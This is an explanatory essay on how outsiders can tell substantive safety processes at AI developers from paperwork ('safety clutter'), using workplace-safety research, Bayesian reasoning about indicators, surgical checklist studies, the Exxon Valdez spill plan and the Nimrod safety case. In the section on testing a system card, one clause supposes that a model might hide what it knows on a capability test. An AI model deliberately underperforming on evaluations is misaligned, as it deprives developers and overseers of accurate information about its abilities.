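# How outsiders can tell substantive safety process from safety clutter at AI developers

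## What outsiders are trying to judge: safety activity and actual risk reduction

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable AI models run safety programmes alongside their research and products. They test models for dangerous abilities, publish policies on what they will do if a model has them, have boards review releases, and give some outside assessors access. Most of what the public knows about these programmes comes from the companies themselves.

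Governments, customers and researchers want to know whether developers' safety programmes make harm less likely, but they can't judge this from the amount of safety activity. A developer can publish longer reports, hold more reviews and hire more safety staff while training, testing and releasing models exactly as before. Outsiders can see the reports and job titles, but it is much harder for them to see what happened in the meeting after a report was circulated. Researchers who study safety in construction, mining, aviation and oil have worked for years on the same gap between safety activity and risk reduction, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI developers.

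### The documents and the bodies

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models). OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Frameworks include capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. For example, if tests showed that a model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, the developer might have to tighten its security and filter the model's answers before release.

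A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has to reach a conclusion that a reader could dispute, whereas a system card can describe a model without concluding that it is safe enough.

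Review boards differ mainly in what they can do. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews risk findings and advises the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, can require safeguards or halt a release. The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, reviews models before release. An outsider wants to know each body's review authority, meaning whether its reviewers can delay, change or stop a decision or only have a right to hear about it first.

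Outside assessors differ in how much access they have. Some raters work only from published documents, and some testers can use a model for a short time before its release. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to internal models, records and staff.

### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Rae and Provan, two safety researchers at Griffith University in Australia, distinguish "safety work" from the "safety of work". Safety work is activity whose primary purpose is managing safety, such as writing assessments, holding reviews and training staff. The safety of work is the actual prevention of injury. Outsiders judging an AI developer need the same distinction, but with "safety of work" broadened slightly to include preventing harm in the training, testing, internal use and release of models.

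In a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) listed the things that directly make a job safer or more dangerous: the environment, the people nearby, the way workers do the task, and their tools. Everything else affects safety indirectly. An induction course, for example, helps only if it changes what a worker knows and that knowledge changes what the worker does on site.

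An equivalent list for an AI developer would include what a model is able and inclined to do, which other systems it can reach, who is monitoring it and how fast they can shut it off. A system card doesn't directly change any of these. For the card to reduce risk, a test has to find a real problem, the finding has to reach somebody with authority, that person has to hold the release or order a safeguard, and the safeguard has to work. A developer can be excellent at finding problems and still not reduce risk if the person with authority doesn't act on them.

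Rae and Provan's model has four kinds of safety work. The model comes from ordinary workplaces, so the AI examples here are illustrations.

- Social safety work is how people in an organisation affirm to each other that they value safety. A chief executive might open a company meeting with a reminder of the dangers of the technology.
- Demonstrated safety work proves safety to people outside, such as regulators and customers. Publishing a system card belongs here, and so does inviting an outside tester whose report the company plans to quote.
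- Administrative safety work means setting rules and following them: keeping the framework up to date, logging which tests a model has gone through, collecting signatures before a launch.
- Physical safety work changes the working environment. On a building site that could mean a guard rail. At an AI developer the nearest match is a change to a model or to the systems around it, for instance cutting a test environment off from the internet, or restricting who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

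One activity can belong to more than one kind. An outside test that the company commissions is a demonstration, and if engineers fix a flaw the testers find, the test has also led to physical safety work.

Rae and Provan's central claim is that safety work is "primarily a performance rather than goal-directed behavior". Their argument does not depend on anyone being insincere. Injury prevention is extremely hard to measure or demonstrate, so evidence of safety work is used in place of evidence of prevention. A company that did no safety work could not convince its stakeholders that it was doing enough, and would then struggle to pursue its core business. Its own people also need the work to make sense of safety in an uncertain world. Safety work may also prevent harm, but on this account that is only part of its purpose.

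Rae gave the inspectors the example of the "safety moment", a short remark about safety at the start of a meeting. He had never met anyone who seriously believed that it makes people safer. He thought companies keep doing it because it lets people put safety first for five minutes before they spend the rest of the meeting trading it off against other aims.

The argument applies to AI developers at least as well as it does to building firms. A building firm can count injuries, though this is a crude measure. The gravest harms that frontier frameworks address have not happened, so developers have very little outcome data to show anyone and present documents instead. Finding that a developer does some of its safety work to satisfy an audience proves little against it, because every developer has to demonstrate safety to somebody, including one with an excellent record of prevention.

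Demonstrating safety does take time away from managing it, though. Provan and Rae described supervisors who used to spend all their time with their crews and now spend half the day on paperwork, much of it safety paperwork. They had also seen companies in some design industries use one team to manage compliance and another to manage safety. An outsider who asked such a company for its safety documents would presumably deal with the compliance team.

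### What safety staff do all day

There is little evidence for or against the claim that much safety work prevents little harm. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020) reviewed the literature on safety professionals and reported no compelling empirical evidence that they improve their organisations' safety outcomes. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, found little or no research on whether safety cases lead to safer systems, although practitioners and regulators in aviation, rail and nuclear power treat them as the central confirmation that a system is safe. This doesn't show that safety professionals or safety cases are useless, because hardly anyone has run the studies that would test their effect.

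For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and an embedded researcher observed for more than 240 hours. The researchers looked for the objective behind each task and sorted the tasks into the four kinds in Rae and Provan's model. Administrative, demonstrated and social work took up the professionals' attention. They found physical safety work organisationally difficult, and the researchers reported an absence of work directed at reducing risks to workers. The professionals often could not state an objective for what they were doing. When their advice conflicted with line management's objectives, those objectives took priority.

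The study covered only twelve people, all of them workplace safety professionals. The researchers had helped devise the four categories and fixed them in advance, so the study can show how the tasks fell across the categories but is a weak test of whether the categories are the right ones. At an AI developer, some safety staff are engineers who train and modify models themselves, so the physical share of their work may well be larger.

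The point about management's priorities is less likely to be a quirk of the sample. The Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a literature review, cites research in which managers regularly ask safety staff about technical matters but rarely about strategic ones, such as which machinery to buy. It also describes safety staff as having fairly low positional power, so they rely on persuasion. For an AI developer, the comparable strategic decisions would be which model to train next and when to release it. A head count of safety staff doesn't show whether anyone consults them on those decisions.

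*Safety clutter and what to do about it* (Provan, 2020) is a talk about procedures and paperwork that people keep up in the name of safety without making operations safer. Provan gives the example of a mine where managers told him how well their pre-start risk assessment was going. Workers filled in a card before each job, which produced hundreds of cards a day. When he asked the managers how they knew the assessment was working, they answered that people were filling in the cards. He and the managers then read a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, and the worker did the job anyway and went back to ticking the boxes.

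An outside inspector who asked for the completion rate would have seen that it was nearly perfect. The number of hazards that workers found and managers fixed would have been far more informative, but nobody at the mine was tracking it.

### How much a sign is worth

An indicator is something outsiders can observe that is more likely if a safety process is substantive than if it is clutter. Its weight depends on how much more likely it is. People tend to ask only whether a serious developer would do the thing in question, which it usually would. Judging the indicator also requires asking whether a developer with an empty process would do it too.

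Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 200 developers have substantive safety processes and the other 100 have clutter. An outsider who knows nothing else about a developer would give it a 50% chance of being substantive. If 95 of the substantive developers and 85 of the cluttered ones publish a long safety report, then 95 of the 180 developers with a report are substantive, so seeing a report raises the outsider's estimate from 50% to about 53%. If 50 of the substantive developers and only 10 of the cluttered ones show some rarer sign, then 50 of the 60 developers with that sign are substantive, so seeing that sign alone raises the estimate from 50% to about 83%.

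The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(sign | substantive) / P(sign | clutter)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is about 1.12 for the report and 5 for the rarer sign. A suspicious reader who starts with a prior of 20% would move to about 22% after seeing the report, or to about 56% after seeing the rarer sign.

A missing sign is also evidence, and in this case the report is more informative than the rarer sign. Only 20 of the 200 developers publish no report, and 5 of those are substantive, so a missing report lowers belief that a developer is substantive from 50% to 25%. The rarer sign is missing at 140 developers, 50 of them substantive, which lowers belief only to about 36%. On these numbers, failing to publish a routine document such as a system card should raise suspicion, but publishing one deserves little credit.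 The existence of an emergency plan is similarly weak evidence, because a plan that claims control over a danger the organization has no realistic means of controlling, which the sociologist Lee Clarke calls a fantasy document, can look as thorough as a plan that would work.

About fifteen signs as weak as the long report would together equal the one rarer sign if they were independent, but they seldom are. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes how assurances built on one another for the lithium batteries of the Boeing 787, which suffered fires in 2013. The battery maker, GS Yuasa, had more than 14,000 cells of similar design in service without one case of thermal runaway, so it ran only a few physical tests. The supplier Thales based its analysis on GS Yuasa's figures, and Boeing based its own on the Thales analysis. Inspectors from the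 US aviation regulator then reviewed the batteries with all these earlier findings of safety in front of them. The four assurances rested mostly on the same few tests. A system card, a board approval and an outside rating can depend on one another in the same way if they all start from a single set of internal test results.

Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for an activity that gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. They observe that regulators typically assume an activity that demonstrates safety would equally have revealed danger. When that assumption is wrong, the activity would have produced a favourable result whether or not the system was safe, so the result's likelihood ratio is close to 1. One cause they identify is that analysts count finding nothing as a success. Their evidence comes from four accidents, chosen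 because beliefs about safety played a large part in each, so it can show how the failure happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

Nobody has a list of AI developers sorted into substantive and cluttered, so an outsider has to judge both likelihoods case by case, preferably for one process at a time. A company can be serious about biological risks and careless about its internal use of models. Even within one company, the same form can be substantive for some workers and clutter for others. Provan describes workers who fill in the week's risk cards over a couple of beers on Sunday, and crews who use the same card to talk through the job and change how they do it.

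How strongly a sign indicates real safety work also changes over time. During Provan and Rae's talk, an inspector with 23 years' experience wrote in that when he started, companies could only show compliance by talking through how they managed safety. Provan read the comment out and added that companies had since become better at having a document ready for each question. Once companies know that outsiders reward a sign, those that don't do the underlying safety work learn to produce it too, and it becomes weaker evidence even if the serious companies change nothing.

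## The safety clutter studies and their tests

The term "safety clutter" comes from a 2018 paper by Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker. They define it as procedures, documents, roles and activities that don't contribute to the safety of operations, regardless of how tedious or popular they are.

Rae's group drew its account of safety clutter from work on other studies and never ran a project on clutter itself. In a podcast interview, Safety Labs by Slice's *How to reduce safety clutter*, Rae said that the group's researchers had spent weeks or months inside organisations for those studies, watching ordinary work and sitting in on meetings. They pooled what they had seen, looked for patterns, and asked safety practitioners which of their tentative conclusions they recognised and which they disputed. This is a reasonable way to learn what clutter looks like and how it arises, but it can't show what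 share of safety work is clutter, because nobody sampled organisations or activities for that purpose. The fact that practitioners recognise a complaint about an activity also doesn't show that the activity fails to prevent injuries.

The paper proposes three tests, which Provan explained as questions to ask about every safety activity:

- Contribution: what should this activity do for the safety of operations?
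- Confidence: how does the organisation know that the activity does it?
- Consensus: do safety staff, managers, technical specialists and the workers it should protect all agree that it helps?

Provan thinks that organisations usually stop at the first question and answer it with an assumption. A company wants its vehicles in working order, so it makes drivers fill in a checklist, and later makes them submit it through a phone app. Nobody checks whether the form leads to safer vehicles. He says people have known for 20 years that forklift inspections before use miss even bald tyres. The mine with 8,000 risk cards had a good answer on contribution, which was finding hazards before work began, but no answer on confidence. For the confidence test, Provan asks for a clear feedback loop, which doesn't have to be a precise measure.

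On consensus, Provan described a safety team of about 150 people who rated about 25 of their own company's safety activities from one to five for how much they reduced risk. More than half of the activities got a neutral rating. Provan took this as deep disagreement within the team, but a neutral score could also mean that most of the team didn't know how much the activities reduced risk, which would be nearly as bad for the company.

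### How clutter forms

The paper gives three main mechanisms: duplication, generalisation and over-specification. Rae's worst case of duplication was a subcontractor's worker who had to sit through five inductions before starting on one site. Everyone involved had acted for a sensible reason. Client and contractor each faced audits, so each needed its own record of an induction. The people running the project found the generic induction too general and added a specific one, but because of the audits, nobody could then remove the generic one.

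Rae's rule of thumb, in the notes to the podcast episode *What is safety clutter?*, is that if two activities perform the same function, at least one of them is unnecessary. This is too simple for AI testing, because a second team that tests a model for the same ability is worth having if it could catch what the first one missed. The second team adds little if it starts from the first team's figures, which was the problem in the chain of battery assurances that Rae and Alexander traced at Boeing. An outsider would need to ask whether either of OpenAI's two overlapping frameworks could catch what the other missed.

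Generalisation means applying a rule beyond the hazard it was written for. Office cleaners at a hazardous site had to train on heavy equipment because the rule covered everyone there. Exempting them might have required another document, a risk assessment proving that they never entered the dangerous area. Managers sometimes extend a rule deliberately to show that safety applies to everybody, which the podcast notes list separately as "symbolic application".

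Attempts at simplification can have the same result. A company may replace its rule book with ten golden rules for all sites, although perhaps three of them matter at any one site. Rae had heard of a manager who needed to tick off all ten at a site where nobody was working at height. He asked someone to put up a ladder so that he could tick the box for working at height, which added a hazard.

Procedures become over-specified gradually. Every written procedure leaves some steps out, and when something goes wrong, somebody adds the missing step. After enough incidents, the procedure fits only the jobs that went wrong. Rae's example is a vehicle check that requires the driver of an electric car to confirm that the fuel cap is on, so the driver has to either lie on the form or do something pointless every day.

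### Why it stays

Rae first heard of the "take 5", a short risk card like the ones at the mine, from a company's general manager for safety, who was complaining about it. The manager could have introduced the card on a whim, with no evidence that it would work, but to remove it he needed the board's approval and evidence that it didn't work.

Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, a researcher in the same laboratory at Griffith, said in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* that all the organisations the group studied demanded no evidence for adding an activity and strong evidence for removing one. Organisations also have far more occasions to add activities, because accident investigations and audits regularly lead to new requirements and almost never to fewer. Rae knows of one exception, the inquiry into the Clapham Junction rail crash in London, which listed the accumulation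 of railway rules among the causes. Shire calls the overall result a ratchet effect.

The 2018 paper suggested making safety activities easier to remove by running controlled trials, in which a company would drop an activity in some places and see whether safety suffered. Rae now says that this hasn't worked. By his account, his group tested specific activities and concluded that they were ineffective and even detrimental, but the companies that had gone to considerable effort to support the trials still use those activities. If so, an activity's long survival is very weak evidence that it works.

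Most companies find it hard to retire a safety activity and explain why. An outsider should give an AI developer some credit for doing so, but only after reading the explanation, because a developer that drops a useful safeguard to save time will also describe it as decluttering.

Outsiders can cause clutter too. Under goal-based regulation, the regulator sets an aim and the company chooses how to meet it, so the company has to show that its choices are good enough. Rae tentatively suspects that this has led to a rapid rise in activities meant mainly to show that safety is adequate. Companies can trace who opens an electronic document, and he says that hardly anyone reads safety manuals except safety departments preparing for audits. Frontier safety frameworks resemble goal-based regulation in that each developer writes its own. Raters and regulators may be creating some of the clutter themselves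 if they reward developers for additional documents.

### What construction researchers found later

For *Decluttering Safety*, a position paper from RMIT University, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people across the Australian construction industry about what they considered clutter. Nine worked for contractors, three for unions, two for clients, two for regulators, one for an employer association and one for a consultancy. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. From the transcripts, the researchers identified nine attributes of clutter, in three groups. "Misintended" practices add no safety value and serve mainly to show compliance. "Excessive" practices were useful until they became too long or too numerous. "Irrelevant" practices no longer match the work.

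Much of the detail concerns the safe work method statement, a document that sets out how a crew will do a high-risk job. A union representative described a 32-page statement. The employer representative said that because nobody reads statements of 60 to 90 pages, companies have added a short card covering the same hazards but kept the full statement. A consultant said that "by trying to cover everything, we cover nothing", and explained that people add to the document after every incident and never remove anything.

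The interviewees also blamed outside checks for safety clutter. One contractor counted nine audits in 20 days. Another had four or five external auditors a year, and the company kept rewriting its system because what satisfied one auditor might not satisfy the next.

The interviewees disagreed with Rae about the law. The employer representative traced clutter to business owners who ask a lawyer how to avoid punishment. Rae says there is direct evidence that paperwork doesn't prevent a prosecution or make a good defence, and that proof of token paperwork can make matters worse. He thinks people cite the law because it is easier than admitting they fear criticism or having done the wrong thing. Each explanation could be true of some people, and 18 interviews can't establish how common each one is.

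Half of the interviewees worked for contractors, who bear much of the cost of the paperwork, and construction companies helped to fund the research. Union representatives and regulators described much the same problems, which makes this less of a weakness. The interviewees may also have learned the idea of clutter from the people who coined it. One contractor told the researchers about a company that tracked its vehicles in real time and still made drivers fill in a journey form. Provan had told almost the same story in his talk five years earlier. Many companies may do this, or a story about one company may have been passed around.

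A larger study, *Safety clutter* by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, followed in June 2026. It combined three day-long focus groups of 29 construction safety experts with about 200 hours of observation on 11 building sites, mostly full shifts spent alongside crews. Its main change to the 2018 concept is to apply it to features of an activity instead of the whole activity. For example, holding the same briefing three times in one morning is clutter, even though a briefing before a job is not. The study distinguishes "conditional" clutter, which an organisation could fix by redesigning the activity, from "pure" clutter, which rests on a false assumption or has outlived its purpose. It defines 11 types under these two headings.

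Two of the types of clutter are easy to imagine at an AI developer. An example of the "overdone" type is a work permit that needed signatures from four departments, although only one had relevant oversight. In the "dead-end" type, people produce something that nobody uses. A site worker said he received a dozen near-miss reports a week, more than he could read, because management wanted the numbers. A near-miss system can be valuable even if some of its reports go unread. Similarly, a system card can have ten useful pages and forty that no decision depends on, so it would be a mistake to call the whole card substantive or cluttered.

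Both construction studies record what people believe about safety activities, and neither measures injuries. Raheemy and colleagues say they do not test whether decluttering prevents serious accidents. Lim and colleagues warn that an organisation could remove a practice that looks like clutter but was protecting someone.

### The surgical checklist

Healthcare staff have the same complaints. PSNet's *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (2023) summarises a survey by Halligan and colleagues of healthcare staff in Britain and Australia, who often named paperwork, duplication and "intentional rounding" (regular scheduled checks on each patient) as low-value practices. But hospitals record deaths, so researchers can compare a safety procedure's results in different places.

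The best-known case is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. It has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and counting the instruments. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) studied what happened after Ontario required hospitals to report publicly on their use of a checklist.

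| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 8 hospitals that volunteered | 101 hospitals in one province |
| Comparison | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | about 109,000 operations before, 106,000 after |
| Deaths (in hospital for Haynes; in hospital or within 30 days for Urbach) | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

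The death rate almost halved in the eight hospitals. In Ontario the fall was small enough to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. So the Ontario hospitals may have had a modest benefit over that period, but not one close to the earlier result.

Critics of the eight-hospital study point out that it had no control group. Death rates might have been falling anyway, and surgical teams may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. Besides introducing the checklist, researchers told each local team where its safety practice was weak, and the teams trained staff to use the list. With roughly 56 deaths before and 32 after, a few unusual months could have changed the result noticeably. However, the researchers did find that behaviour had changed. The share of patients who received all six of the basic safety steps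 they tracked rose from about 34% to 57%.

The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape disputed the Ontario result in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial in the journal that published the study. He thought the likely explanation was that staff had not really used the checklist, although hospitals reported almost complete compliance. He argued that ticking boxes doesn't prevent complications, and that teaching a surgical team to work differently takes much longer than the three months over which the study measured each hospital's results. Ontario's death rate was also already low, so there was less room for improvement.

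Leape's explanation is plausible, but the Ontario study can't confirm it, because nobody watched the operations. A defender of any checklist can blame a disappointing result on staff who didn't use it properly, and nobody can prove the defender wrong without independent observation of its use. The most natural reading of the two studies is still that the same procedure saved lives in one place and was clutter in the other, but they don't prove this, because they differ in their patients and methods. Whether or not Leape is right about Ontario, almost complete reported compliance there came with little or no measurable benefit, much as it did with the cards at the mine.

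### Testing one line of a system card

Suppose a developer gives every new model the same 200 multiple-choice questions on laboratory biology and prints the score in every system card. The last five models all scored above 90%. The developer bases its biological safeguards on a different test, in which volunteers try to plan laboratory work with the model's help.

To test for contribution, an outsider can ask which decision would have been different if the model had scored 60%. If the answer is none, the score contributes nothing, unless it has a less obvious use. A sudden drop could warn engineers that the testing software was broken or that the model was hiding what it knew, but only if somebody is looking for such drops and has a plan for responding to one. An outsider can partly apply this test by reading the framework and the card side by side. If neither connects the score to an action,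 the outsider has reason for suspicion, though not proof, because the connection may exist in an internal document.

The confidence test depends on whether anyone at the company has checked that the score is meaningful, for instance by comparing it with how much each model helped the volunteers. The consensus test requires the views of several groups. The testers may no longer think the questions are useful, while the people who assemble the card keep them for continuity and the executives who approve the release never look at them. Only insiders know these things, and a developer has little reason to publish them.

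An outsider therefore needs substitutes, and the best one for confidence is probably a track record. This could be a published case in which a result from this test delayed a release or led to a new safeguard, or a notice that the company retired the test because every model now passes it. A threshold set before the test was run also helps, because it shows what the company had committed to do with the result. Outsiders can check all of this without access to the company, but only if it has published the awkward parts of its history.

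Consensus is harder to replace. An assessor allowed to interview staff could follow Shire's recommendation to list the safety activities people take part in and ask them what would happen if each one stopped. Asking testers, release managers and security engineers separately would show whether their answers match. Former employees can give assessors without that access some of this information, although they may be unusually critical of the company.

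Favourable answers from current staff are not fully reliable. Rae says workers often tell a safety manager that they like an activity because saying so is safer for their jobs, and Provan would be very worried about an organisation in which everyone praised every form. A developer's announcement that its staff unanimously support its safety process is therefore weak evidence that the process is substantive. Disagreement among staff isn't conclusive either, since Raheemy and colleagues note that one group can find an activity a burden while another sees it as protective or necessary.

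### What else paperwork does

One objection is that paperwork has uses besides directly preventing harm. People who never meet, such as night and day shifts, can use it to coordinate. A written rule gives a worker a reason to stop a job that a supervisor wants finished. Records also let investigators find out afterwards who knew what, and without them a company is very hard to hold to account.

The researchers accept much of this. Shire says each of the pressures behind clutter can contribute significantly to safety in the right circumstances. Rae says that in some fields all the paperwork could be essential. Coordination isn't really a counterexample to their definition. A handover note that stops the day shift from starting a broken machine contributes to the safety of operations, so it passes the first test.

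Accountability is the more difficult case. Rae is content to keep a document that exists only because an auditor will check it, as long as everyone is honest about the reason. He objects to calling it risk management and to the time it takes from supervisors. The union representatives in the RMIT study also complained that employers use the records to hold the wrong person to account, by producing the procedure after an accident and blaming the worker who didn't follow it.

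The accountability argument is stronger for AI developers than for builders. A building inspector can visit a site and look at the scaffolding, but most people who want to check a developer's claims have only what it publishes. Even the unused biology score might let an outside researcher show, years later, that a developer knew its models were improving faster than it admitted. That is a good reason to keep publishing the score, but it isn't evidence that the developer manages biological risk well.

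## Plans that could not work: oil spills, evacuations and the Nimrod safety case

Hospitals can check whether a safety procedure works against recorded deaths, and mines can check against counts of broken machines, but a plan for a catastrophe that has never happened is much harder to check. Lee Clarke, the sociologist who coined "fantasy document", studied such plans, including those for cleaning up enormous oil spills and delivering the post after a nuclear war. His cases are useful for reading AI developers' frameworks, which also deal with harms that have no track record.

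In a 2010 essay, *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke traces the term "fantasy documents" to a research trip to Alaska. He found a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill in the public library at Valdez, the small town where the trans-Alaska pipeline ends. He later told a former oil industry employee in an Anchorage bar that the plans he was studying "read like fantasy documents".

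Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that managers who face an unprecedented danger still have to convince people that they can control it. They have no relevant experience, so they rely on experience with more familiar dangers. Guillén's (2001) review of the book gives the example of electric utilities, which regularly deal with storms and floods and have plans for them that work. When utilities had to plan for a nuclear accident, they used their storm plans as a blueprint, as if a meltdown were a larger storm. This turns uncertainty, where nobody can estimate the odds or the consequences, into a risk that experts can declare acceptable. The managers then present the plan to regulators, courts and the public as a promise they can keep.

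The US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war set out who would replace whom if someone died and what transport would be available. When a congressional committee examined it in the early 1980s, members asked who would be left to write letters or read them.

In Clarke's account, these plans come out of conflicts among companies, regulators, local governments, courts and protesters, each of whom wants something in writing. He does not think a few powerful people invent them to deceive everyone else. Like Rae and Provan's account of safety work as performance, his doesn't require anyone to be insincere.

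### The spill Alyeska planned for

On 24 March 1989 the supertanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude oil. Alyeska, the company through which seven oil companies ran the pipeline and its terminal, was responsible for the immediate response. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) reports on ten days of interviews and document collecting in Alaska that July. Alyeska's plan for the sound was 248 pages long, perhaps two-thirds of it maps and equipment lists.

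The plan included scenarios for spills of 4,000 and 200,000 barrels. Alyeska had objected to writing the larger scenario, but state regulators insisted. Alyeska gave it two pages and said at the start that such a spill was "highly unlikely".

The table compares the scenario with Clarke's account of the real spill and the one in *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, the US government's report to the President (Skinner and Reilly, 1989). Booms are floating barriers that contain oil, skimmers collect it from the surface, and dispersants are chemicals that break it into fine drops.

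| | Alyeska's 200,000-barrel scenario | The Exxon Valdez spill |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 8.4 million gallons | nearly 11 million gallons |
| Weather | seas under 5 feet, wind of 5 knots | calm at first, 70 mph winds by the third day |
| Booms and skimmers | on site within 5 hours | first equipment after more than 10 hours |
| Dispersant | no arrival time given | 4,000 gallons on hand, nearly 500,000 needed |
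| Coordination | every agency knows its role | confusion over who was in charge |

Alyeska expected to recover half of the oil at sea and another 15% from the shore, leaving 5% in the environment after evaporation and natural dispersal. Clarke wrote in 2010 that nobody had recovered as much as 20% of a spill on open water. He thinks the planners took assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them to the large spill with little change. The scenarios support his explanation. The large spill is fifty times the size of the small one, but Alyeska assumed the same seas, currents and visibility for both, and slightly less wind for the large one.

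Some people in Alaska thought that the plan was sound and that Alyeska had carried it out badly. The response barge was about to be replaced, so its 7,000 feet of boom were on shore, and reloading them delayed it by ten hours. In their view, a faster crew could have contained the oil during the two days that the water stayed calm. Clarke doubted that any amount of boom would have been enough, and Skinner and Reilly also judged that the booms and skimmers then in use in the United States were physically incapable of handling the spill. Nobody got boom to the ship in time to settle the question, but there was too little dispersant for the whole plan to have worked, even if Alyeska had carried it out better.

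Theo Polasek, an Alyeska executive, defended the company by telling the state's inquiry that everyone who reviewed the plan had known its limits (*Statement of Theo L. Polasek*, 1989). He said the reviewers had learned from it that even a 4,000-barrel spill, in ideal conditions and with every clean-up method available, would leave oil on the shore. The plan's small scenario supports this, with about 40% of the oil reaching land. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Alyeska deceived its regulators, but the people who lived on the sound had not reviewed the plan. A fishermen's representative told the Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), which ran the inquiry, that the public believed Alyeska could clean up a spill because the industry had been saying so for years.

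### Evacuating Long Island

The Long Island Lighting Company needed an evacuation plan before it could run its Shoreham nuclear plant at full power. The plant stood on Long Island, a crowded strip of land east of New York City. According to Guillén, Clarke's main objections to such plans are that moving hundreds of thousands of people takes a long time even if nobody panics, and that planners can't assume bus drivers and emergency workers will stay at their posts while their own families are in danger.

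A storm evacuation is a poor precedent for a meltdown evacuation. People can see a storm and usually have some warning of it, and drivers who go to work during one aren't usually worried about radiation. A utility could be excellent at restoring power after storms and still not know whether its evacuation plan for a meltdown would work.

The local and state governments opposed the plant, and it never went into commercial operation, so no accident ever tested the plan. Clarke therefore has only arguments to support his criticism of it, whereas he can cite what happened to support his criticism of Alyeska. The plan might have worked better than he expects. But the people who promise that a plan will work should have to prove it, and in this case they had no evacuation of similar size and kind to cite as evidence.

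### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the immediate cause was fuel touching something very hot. The fire was in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection.

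The aircraft had a safety case, which should have identified this kind of danger. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* dates the work to 2001–2005 and puts its cost at £400,000. By then the Nimrod had been in service for more than 30 years, so BAE Systems and the project team were justifying an aircraft that was already flying.

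BAE Systems left much of the Nimrod hazard analysis unfinished. According to the inquiry's findings, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, it left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. One of these was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around a hot-air duct, which the inquiry identified as the critical hazard. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the job properly.

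Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long. To someone who assumes that, an open hazard looks like missing paperwork. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The inquiry said this rupture should have been a "wake up call".

BAE Systems replied, in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident. Even if that is right, it is a weak defence of the safety case. The safety case listed a catastrophic fire hazard without properly assessing it, which would have been a serious failure even if XV230 had landed safely.

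The Nimrod safety case doesn't quite fit Clarke's definition of a fantasy document, because engineers knew how to assess a hot duct near a fuel pipe, whereas nobody knew how to collect millions of gallons of oil from open sea. The number of open entries on the Nimrod hazard list would have been very informative to anyone who could see it, unlike the completion rate of the mine's risk cards. Appointing an independent adviser did not prevent the handover of an unfinished analysis.

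Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the inquiry's recommendations for better safety cases, which include making them succinct, easy to understand, "home-grown" and less reliant on documents. The inquiry also wanted to rename them "risk cases", a title that doesn't presume the conclusion. UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the military aviation regulator set up after the inquiry, records that the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations and rejected four, including the new name.

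### When writing takes the place of reducing the risk

Guillén complains that Clarke never quite decides whether fantasy documents have no effect or make the danger worse. In some passages, organisations with these plans carry on exactly as before. Towards the end of the book, Clarke suggests that they become less vigilant and pass up chances to learn because they believe their plan is effective. Guillén suspects that the plans do add to the danger, but he thinks the book needed better support for this.

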